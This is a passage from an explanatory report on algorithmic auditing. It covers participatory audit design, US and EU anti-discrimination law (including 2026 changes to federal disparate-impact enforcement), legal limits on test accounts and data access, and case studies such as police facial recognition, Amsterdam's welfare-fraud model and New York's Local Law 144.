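A newer test by journalists, which covered how chatbots handle false stories, had more favourable results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot could pass this test and still credit a true story to the wrong newspaper, so the results don't show that the problems the broadcasters found have gone away.

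### Doctors, caseworkers and families

In medicine, professional knowledge can change what an auditor measures as well as how she judges the results. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the health algorithm that predicted patients' costs, is both a doctor and an academic. An auditor with no medical knowledge might have accepted cost as a reasonable measure of need and not compared the scores with patients' illnesses.

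Clinicians can also judge how much each error matters. Suppose two medical chatbots each give 5 wrong answers out of 100, but one gets the history of drugs wrong and the other gets doses wrong. Their error rates are the same, but a pharmacist who rated the severity of each mistake would rate the dosing errors as more dangerous.

Professionals don't see everything, though, and may have interests that conflict with those of the people they serve. In an audit of a tool that scores calls to a child abuse hotline, caseworkers could explain when they override the score, or why an official finding of neglect is an unreliable sign of what happened at home. Parents could describe what an investigation does to a family even when investigators find nothing. An auditor who relied on the agency's records might count such an investigation as a harmless error.

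The two groups could therefore want different measures. Parents may care most about how often the tool wrongly flags a family, while caseworkers may worry more about the children it misses. Neither group can speak for the children. The auditor should probably start with separate workshops, because a parent may not criticise an agency freely in front of someone who can recommend taking her child away. The auditor can then bring the groups' proposals together, publish both error rates and explain how she chose between them.

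These workshops should take place before she decides on the measure. If she asks for comments on finished results, participants can object to her interpretation but can no longer get her to collect the missing data.

### Making participation count

Ordinary people appear capable of more than reporting problems and marking answers. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 people assessed 13 government systems that use algorithms to inform decisions. They adjusted their judgements to the context and applied their ideas of fairness consistently. But they didn't always prioritise the biases they recognised, so an auditor should ask separately whether something is a problem and whether fixing it is a priority.

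Organisers can ask for people's views and then ignore them. A company that invites users to a workshop can advertise their involvement while keeping full control over what it tests and changes. Participants might then lend credibility to an audit that left out their main concern.

The most direct remedy is to give participants a binding say over the scope, agreed in writing before the work starts. For example, an auditor could reserve a third of the testing budget for harms that participants choose, and promise that the company can't veto their choices. She could also publish every proposal she rejected, with her reasons, and let participants add a dissent to the final report. An outside auditor can offer these terms herself, but a contracted auditor needs the client's agreement, which some companies will refuse.

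Participants with a binding say might spend the reserved budget on a vivid but rare harm, or neglect a group that isn't represented. The auditor can show them evidence of how many people each harm affects, but she can't overrule their choice if it is to be binding. Reserving only part of the budget limits the damage from a poor choice. The auditor should keep control of the statistics, and nobody should be able to change the measures after seeing the results.

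Participants who control the scope still can't force the company to fix what they find. Their agreement should therefore also say who outside the company will receive the report, and set a deadline for the company to publish a response.

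## How law sets the standard and limits the auditor

A court will apply its own standard, whatever error rate a panel of customers decides to accept. The law gives an auditor expectations to test a system against. It also restricts how she may test it, because using fake accounts or other people's health records can get her into legal trouble. Lawmakers can require an audit, or make one a condition of immunity from lawsuits, as Goodman and Trehu (2023) note in *Algorithmic Auditing*.

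### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

American employment law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It also recognises claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers.

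Congress added the claim to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the steps and argues for a narrower reading of each:

| What must be shown | Who must show it | What an auditor can contribute | The 2026 opinion's reading |
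|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | Selection rates at each stage, and experiments on the tool | The applicant must prove causation throughout the case |
| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | A check on whether scores predict performance | Common tests are presumed job related, and a reasonable business purpose is enough |
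| The employer refuses an alternative with less impact | The applicant | A comparison with modified versions of the tool | The alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account |

An audit helps most directly with showing the disparity. The applicant also has to identify the practice that caused it, so an unbalanced workforce isn't enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case based on the different racial make-up of cannery and non-cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery. An auditor should therefore record who passes each stage of hiring. If the stages can't be separated for analysis, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets applicants challenge the process as a whole.

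To assess the employer's justification, the auditor needs to know how the tool relates to the job. She could check whether people with higher scores later perform better, whether a test contains tasks from the job, or whether it measures a trait the job requires. The first check needs performance records, which only the employer is likely to have. Even if scores correlate well with performance, a court must decide whether that justifies the disparity.

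An auditor who can modify the tool can also look for a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a hiring tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women to interviews, so the women's selection rate is 0.70 times the men's. When the auditor removes a penalty for career breaks, the tool advances 90 men and 80 women, which raises the ratio to 0.89 and still gives the employer 170 people to interview. But the old version rejected some of these people, so nobody knows how well they would do the job. The employer would have to try the new version, or test those candidates in some other way, to show that it is equally effective.

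### What an impact ratio can prove

An impact ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice or the gap may be due to chance. If a tool advances 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65 per cent of the time.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. If a tool advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. Under the federal guidelines that contained the four-fifths rule, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the numbers were small.

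A good overall ratio can also hide an unlawful stage of a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

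Software developers have often ignored these details. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how the field of responsible AI turned one part of discrimination law into a general "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. An engineer who sees a score of 0.81 from such a toolkit could wrongly conclude that the product is lawful.

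The law also limits how an employer can respond to a bad ratio. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex. An auditor should therefore recommend changes that apply to every applicant, such as removing the career-break penalty, and explain how they would affect the quality of selection.

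### Federal enforcement in 2026

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official backing. It came from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the order directs the EEOC to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits.

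In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own rules, effective 31 July (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In August the Federal Trade Commission also abandoned disparate-impact cases (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

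On 8 December the EEOC rescinded the Uniform Guidelines and stopped requiring larger employers to report their workers' race and sex every year, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) confirms that the 2–1 vote covered the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC had earlier said rescission would not affect how other agencies used the guidelines.

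None of this repeals Title VII. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because they can still be held liable for it. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and it expressly leaves aside age discrimination, the subject of a large collective lawsuit against the hiring software company Workday.

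Former leaders of the civil rights agencies dispute the opinion's reading of the law. They object that it relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. That is a good reason not to treat the opinion as settled law. But the opinion also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court could take the same approach to employment.

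The EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. This makes matched applications more useful to an auditor who wants the agency's attention, because a tool that changes its answer when only the name changes is treating people differently by race or sex. But an employer who didn't know about the bias would probably deny intending it, and a matched test can't show whether the employer intended it.

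Ending the annual reports removes a source of leads. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes them as one of the first things investigators examined, although they were rarely enough to prove discrimination. The reports covered workers, not applicants, so an auditor of a hiring tool always needed other records to calculate selection rates.

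### Separating qualifications from gender in job advertisements

A legal standard can change how an auditor builds her test. Suppose Facebook shows a job advertisement for software engineers mostly to men. This could be discrimination, but it could also be because the audience includes more qualified men, women use the site less, or other advertisers pay more to reach women. US law lets employers target advertisements by qualification but not by gender, so an auditor needs to separate the effect of gender from the effect of qualifications.

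Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of advertisements at the same time for similar jobs at companies with different proportions of women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and Instacart, a grocery service with many women drivers. Both jobs needed much the same qualifications. The researchers also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller.

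They gave each pair the same target audience and budget, then compared the share of women among the people who saw each advertisement. Suppose women made up 35 per cent of those who saw the Domino's advertisement and 50 per cent of those who saw the Instacart one. Women's qualifications or time online might explain the first figure on its own, but not the gap between the two, because those factors apply equally to both advertisements. Since the gap is the evidence, neither advertisement has to reach equal numbers of men and women.

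LinkedIn, unlike Facebook, did not report the gender of the people an ad reached. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of men from some areas and women from others, then inferred gender from the location of each view. On Facebook, they found a significant gender gap for all three kinds of job, in the same direction as the gender skew in each company's existing workforce. They did not find such a gap on LinkedIn, though this doesn't prove that none existed.

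In legal terms, Imana and colleagues identified a disparity in a particular practice and ruled out differences in qualifications as the reason for it. They could not tell whether Facebook's software had learned from biased data or was predicting who would click, and they did not test an alternative way to deliver the advertisements. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, but the employer had not asked for the skew, and a court would have to decide whether an advertising platform is any of these.

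These results predate a 2022 settlement between the Justice Department and Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who see it, and said it would extend the system to job advertisements. An auditor would need to repeat the test to know how Facebook delivers advertisements today.

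### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An auditor can measure the disadvantage and test whether a less harmful version would achieve the same aim, but a court decides whether the aim is legitimate and whether the practice is appropriate and necessary.

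EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that allowed only people with two years in their job to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap too small, on the face of it, to show sex discrimination, but said that a smaller gap could be evidence if it persisted for a long time. An auditor with several years of data should therefore report each year separately.

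The claimant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid men more on average than women, and the women could not tell how its system set their pay. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help an applicant who has an outside audit showing a gap but can't see how the hiring software works.

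The EU's AI Act will add duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, including on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Until then, an auditor can still test a hiring tool against equality and data protection law.

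Even after those dates, most developers of hiring tools will assess their own compliance with the Act, so it won't guarantee an independent audit.

### Fake accounts and computer-misuse law

Many websites' terms of service forbid automated data collection and false accounts, two of the most useful methods for an outside auditor. If an auditor breaks these terms, the company can close her accounts or sue her for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that bans access to a computer without authorisation.

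Christian Sandvig, who had helped name the algorithm audit, challenged that law with other researchers and a media company. Some of them wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious employers and job-seekers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely violating a public website's terms of service was not a crime under the law. The planned research was therefore legal, and he dismissed the case as moot. Other courts don't have to follow his decision.

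The Supreme Court also narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken that law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can make part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges, but a later administration can change that policy.

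These decisions don't protect an auditor from a civil lawsuit. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data analytics company, had probably not broken the anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. An academic with a few dozen test accounts is less likely to be sued than a business, but the threat of legal costs may still stop her.

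*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing systems in good faith and disclosing problems responsibly. An independent body, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't exclude their critics. Because the promise is voluntary, it would cover only the companies that make it. A law could protect researchers whichever company's systems they test, but lawmakers would need to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude people who steal personal data while claiming to do research.

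Existing protections for security researchers may not cover people looking for bias. In 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI from the US ban on bypassing digital locks.

### Collecting data on race and health

An auditor usually can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but privacy law may stop her from finding out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Job applicants may not feel free to refuse if the employer asks for consent. In the United States, lenders generally can't ask applicants about race unless the loan is a mortgage.

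The AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. But this exception is for companies responsible for AI systems and doesn't give an outside auditor a right to their data. She could ask an independent body to hold the sensitive records and release only totals for each group. If the audit needs only the system's outputs, she could test it with fictitious applicants whose ethnicity and disabilities are invented.

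Auditors also infer race or sex from names and addresses, but mistakes can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, with equal numbers of each, and the auditor wrongly labels a random fifth of each group. She will measure rates of 48 and 42 per cent, which give an impact ratio of 0.875 instead of the true 0.80. Inferring someone's ethnicity can also create sensitive data about them, so the method doesn't necessarily avoid the privacy problem.

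### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. It offers separate routes to public and non-public data.

To get non-public data, a researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. Her project must help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU or assess what the platform is doing about it. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would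 endanger security or trade secrets.

This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The route to public data has been available for longer, has less demanding conditions and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. Platforms have resisted it. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had banned eligible researchers from scraping its public data, so a company can't always rely on its terms to keep researchers out.

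Under Article 40, a European team could improve on the job-advertisement audit by asking Facebook or LinkedIn for the gender breakdown of the people who saw thousands of real advertisements, instead of buying a few pairs of advertisements itself. The law also requires platforms to keep public archives of advertisements, as Panigutti and colleagues note, but the archives don't have to show how many men and women saw each advertisement. The team would still have to persuade the regulator that the skew was a systemic risk.

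Article 40 wouldn't help an auditor of a smaller company's hiring software. She would need the company's cooperation, a court order or another law that gave her access.

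## Joining measurement, fieldwork and legal analysis in one audit

A platform's records could show a researcher how many women saw a job advertisement, but not whether the women who missed it would have applied, or whether showing it to fewer women than men was unlawful. To answer all three questions, an auditor has to combine measurement with legal analysis and fieldwork, such as interviews and observation. She can do these one after another, at the same time, or with one built into another.

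### Three ways to combine methods

When methods are used in sequence, the auditor uses the results of one to decide what to do with the next. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* describes research on Serbia's Social Card registry, which combines government data to help decide who can get social assistance. A social worker explained that someone in extreme poverty might still have several cars registered in their name that they had sold for scrap. Before the registry, social workers knew to disregard such records. After hearing this, an auditor who might never have thought to look at car records could count how many people had lost assistance because of a registered car, then check how many of those cars still existed.

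If she finds few such cases, she shouldn't dismiss the social worker's account, because people who gave up on claiming may be missing from the records. She should show the figures to the people she interviewed and, if they can't explain the mismatch, report the problem as real but apparently uncommon.

In a parallel design, different people test the software, conduct the interviews and analyse the law, and they compare their findings only at the end. Agreement is stronger evidence than in a sequential design because none of them influenced the others. If they disagree, the auditor should check whether they studied the same version of the system, over the same period, with the same groups of people. If they did, and their findings can't all be true, she needs more evidence. If they were answering different questions, she should report each answer separately, because findings such as "accurate"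 and "unlawful" can't be averaged.

In an embedded design, a legal or social question determines how the experiment works. For example, the audit of job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn built the legal distinction between qualifications and gender into its pairs of jobs. Experimenters need to know about such a distinction, and any disagreement over it, before they collect data. If two lawyers disagree about which jobs are comparable, the auditor can run the experiment both ways, but she can't fix a badly chosen comparison afterwards.

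### Police facial recognition

In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) asked whether police in England and Wales met minimum legal and ethical standards when they used facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist. She wrote 41 yes-or-no questions, drawing on government guidance, court judgments, earlier research and conversations with 35 people from the police, government, universities and civil society. She then answered the questions for three trials using public information. A "yes" earned one point, and a question that nobody could answer from that information earned none.

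Adding up her scores gives these totals:

| | South Wales Police, live cameras, 2017–19 | Metropolitan Police, live cameras, 2016–19 | South Wales Police, phone app, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (19 questions) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making (8) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (41) | 3 | 1 | 7 |

In the two trials with live cameras, police confirmed only 24 per cent of the software's matches as correct in South Wales and 19 per cent in London. Forces often publish a figure that makes the software look more accurate, the share of everyone scanned who was wrongly matched. If cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong, the force can report an error rate of 0.07 per cent, although most of the people its officers might stop were wrongly matched.

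The phone app did much better, returning the right person as the top result every time officers used it, and earned the only point available for performance. But its watchlist included every custody image that South Wales Police held, even those of people who had been arrested but never convicted. Radiya-Dixit considers it unlawful to keep those images. The app could have passed a purely technical audit, and a legal review of the watchlists alone would not have shown how often the live cameras picked out the wrong person.

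These are parallel strands, and the scorecard handles disagreement between them badly, because a point gained for accuracy can offset one lost on legality. Human rights law doesn't allow this, because police must first show that their interference with privacy has a clear legal basis, then that it is necessary, and then that it is proportionate. Better accuracy might help show that the app is necessary, but it can't make up for a missing legal basis.

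The scores also mix up bad conduct and secrecy. The Metropolitan Police tested its software for bias but didn't publish the results, so it received the same zero as a force that had never tested. That is fair as a judgement of transparency, but not as a measure of what the police did. The low score for South Wales Police's live cameras isn't independent evidence either, because the Court of Appeal had already ruled that trial unlawful in 2020 and Radiya-Dixit based some of her questions on the judgment. She also revised the questions after trying them on these three cases. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), who later wrote up the audit for other researchers, concluded that all three trials had failed to meet the standards. Someone should now test the questions on a trial that wasn't used to develop them.

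### Targeted advertising

In *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Michelle Lam and her colleagues used an embedded design to study whether online advertisements aimed at a particular person work better on that person. An ordinary audit of the advertising software could show who receives which advertisements, but not how people respond to them.

The researchers recruited 244 paid volunteers for two weeks and collected more than 500,000 advertisements from their web browsers. In the first week, the volunteers saw their normal advertisements. In the second, the researchers paired them at random and swapped all the advertisements within each pair. They measured outcomes that matter to advertisers, such as clicks and whether people later recognised an advertisement, and outcomes that matter to users, such as whether the advertisements interested them and made them feel represented.

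The volunteers responded better to advertisements meant for them than to those meant for their partners. But within a week they had begun to get used to their partners' advertisements, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of targeting comes from seeing similar advertisements repeatedly. A survey without the swap could not have revealed this, because the volunteers would have had nothing to compare their usual advertisements with.

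After the swap, each volunteer saw advertisements targeted at somebody else, so the experiment can't show how well targeting performs against advertisements that a website chooses to suit the page. A regulator considering a ban on targeting would want that comparison. A lawyer or policy expert involved in the design could have asked for a third group who saw advertisements matched to the page.

If the two kinds of measure disagree, for instance because people click more on advertisements they dislike, the auditor shouldn't combine them into one effectiveness score. The disagreement would itself be a finding, because it would show that advertisers and users want different things from the system.

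### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined whether the city had succeeded.

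The journalists mostly used their methods one after another. A public records request in 2023 gave them documents and code that helped them decide what to test. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data about individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says this arrangement was the first of its kind that it knew of. Interviews with officials, welfare recipients and critics helped explain how the project developed and why it failed.

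The city judged fairness by whether the model wrongly flagged the same share of every group. Its first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The choice of measure determined which group seemed worse off, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

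To fix the gap, the city changed how much the model learned from each past case. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. Most of the gap disappeared when the city tested the new model on earlier applications. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. In November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

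An auditor who read only the city's documents could have reached the opposite conclusion. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating. The pilot is better evidence because it shows how the model performed in use.

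Statistical tests alone would have missed a more basic objection. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and people who represent them. The council persuaded the city to drop some of the model's inputs, including age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the project, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Tests could not settle this objection because it concerned what the city ought to do, and it would have applied even to a perfectly unbiased model. The journalists were therefore right to report it alongside the test results.

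The tests also depended on the city's judgement and honesty. Its investigators decided which applications had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. The journalists saw no sign that officials had altered the figures, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also overstates the mathematics when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Chouldechova proved that certain measures can't all be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ, but a bad enough model can still improve on several of them at once.

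### Turning a law into criteria

The journalists could follow the story wherever it led. An auditor who has to certify that a company complies with a law needs something more predictable. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a "criterion audit", which breaks a law or other norm into statements that an auditor can check, and lists the evidence required for each. (The lead author is Khoa Lam, not Michelle Lam.)

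The auditor first learns how the system works and which parts of it the law covers. The company then submits evidence, which the auditor verifies, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. She publishes her verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

The team wrote 14 criteria for New York City's Local Law 144. Eight concern the impact ratios that the law requires, including which data the company used and what it counted as a good outcome for a candidate. Three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias and does the job, and three cover whether the company has properly assessed that risk. The law doesn't explicitly require the last six, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't vouch for the ratios without knowing how the company made the choices behind them.

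The same approach would work for a welfare model like Amsterdam's. Two criteria might be:

| | Mistaken investigations | Objections from welfare recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | No group should bear much more than its share of mistaken investigations | People whom the model affects should have a say in it |
| Criterion | In six months of live use, the share of applicants wrongly investigated in any gender or nationality group is no more than 1.25 times the share in any other | Before live use, the city has answered in writing every objection from the council that represents welfare recipients |
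| Required evidence | Counts for each group, the instructions for deciding that an investigation was mistaken, and a repeat of the calculation in front of the auditor | The council's letters and minutes, the city's dated replies, and interviews with council members about whether the replies dealt with their objections |

The gap between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot had a ratio of 1.22. A gap that large would pass the first criterion, but it would fail if the limit were 1.2. The norm provides no basis for choosing between the two limits, so whoever writes the criterion is making policy. The second criterion is easy to check, but a city could meet it while rejecting every objection. The auditor could require the council's consent instead, but that would give the council a veto that no law had granted.

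Lam and colleagues prefer the company to run the tests and the auditor to check them. They argue that an auditor who runs her own tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially. This argument seems weak, because the company has a stronger motive to choose tests that make its system look good. They argue more convincingly that checking is more efficient when a company has many systems and its own audit team. All of them work for BABL AI, which carries out such audits, and they acknowledge that they would benefit if more companies had to be audited.

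### Open interviews and outside investigations

A criterion audit can find only the problems that someone listed in advance. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, rely mainly on open questions instead. They designed their Impact-AI method for projects that claim to serve society or the environment, such as by using AI to track endangered species. The auditor interviews the project's leader twice and its technical lead twice. The 218 questions cover, for example, why the project needs AI at all, who influenced its design and how much energy it uses. The auditor adapts some questions to the project, studies its documents and, where it seems necessary, interviews users or other people the system affects. Finally, the auditor answers 32 assessment questions on a five-point scale from green to red.

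This kind of audit could reveal a harm or benefit that no law mentions, but its ratings leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. One rating depends on whether the project has a "convincing and well-reflected" account of how its work will lead to the change it wants. Züger and colleagues suggest describing the best and worst case for each rating. Until those descriptions exist, two auditors should rate the same interviews separately and publish how often they agree. The core interviews are also with people who have strong reasons to think well of the project. Interviews with the people it affects should probably be compulsory, particularly because the project's owners must agree to the audit.

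Amnesty wrote its 2025 toolkit for journalists, campaigners and community groups, who often can't count on any cooperation. It covers government systems, and takes its standards from international human rights law because states have already agreed to follow it. Testimony from affected people is the core of the evidence, and the statistical work depends on what the investigators can obtain:

- With the model, its code and its data, they can test it directly, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam.
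- With only the code, they can rebuild the system and run it on public population data or invented claimants, as investigators did with a French welfare algorithm.
- With neither, they can request its decisions broken down by group and compare them with those from another method, such as random selection. Investigators took this approach in Sweden.

Amnesty also advises investigators to compare official documents with what people have told them. For example, if single mothers describe being investigated repeatedly, the investigators can check whether the model uses family circumstances as an input. Amnesty's own research on Denmark's welfare system took about two years, from May 2022 to April 2024. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that the first year was spent on desk research.

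Under the toolkit, investigators plan their campaigns and possible lawsuits from the start. That should make their findings more useful, but it also gives the investigators a motive to look hardest for evidence that supports the campaign. They can guard against this by choosing their statistical tests in advance and publishing all the results, as a criterion auditor would.

### Are broad audits too vague?

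Broad audits can be harder to interpret and compare than narrow ones. In Radiya-Dixit's scorecard, a trial loses one point for failing to provide documents in accessible formats and immigrants' languages, the same as for having no clear limits on whom the police can put on a watchlist. A score of 7 therefore doesn't mean that a trial was more than twice as ethical as one that scored 3. She suggests that a later version could weight the questions and give partial credit. Impact-AI has a similar problem. Its auditors adapt some of the questions, so two projects could get the same rating for different reasons. Impact ratios are much easier to compare, if the auditors calculated them in the same way.

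The usual objection to a narrow audit is that it may give a precise answer to the wrong question. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. An auditor who compares those shares will report a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But if the first page has 20 names and 15 belong to men, then 15 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women appear on it, a ratio of 0.33. The auditor would have known to count the first page if she had watched a recruiter use the tool. The Barcelona audit found a similar contrast in real data between hiring overall and shortlisting for some kinds of job.

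This is a good reason to do fieldwork before choosing a measure, but it doesn't justify a vague one. The auditor can count the candidates on the first page as precisely as those above the median. She can then use the same count for every tool that displays candidates this way, and describe her other findings in words instead of adding them to a total score.

Some audit questions are narrow. For example, a lawyer who needs to know whether a tool gives lower scores to applicants with Black names will learn more from a few thousand matched applications than from interviews with the company's managers. For most other audits, a few interviews before the test are probably a better use of a small budget than a long checklist after it.

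## What New York's compulsory bias audits showed

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* is a rare case in which lawmakers, rather than the auditor, made most of an audit's design decisions. The law bans employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

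The tool doesn't have to pass the audit, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using it. An employer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation.

### How the city settled the design

The City Council passed the law in November 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The department published two drafts of its rules before adopting a final version. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the second draft and interviewed 17 people with experience of the audits. Hiring platforms and software vendors mostly thought the law was too broad, while civil society groups feared that companies would evade it. Some of the researchers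 had themselves submitted comments on the civil society side.

The law requires audits to measure only disparities by sex, race and ethnicity. The categories come from the EEOC's workforce report for larger employers, and the rules add combinations such as Black women. An employer can therefore comply without learning how its tool treats disabled, pregnant or older applicants.

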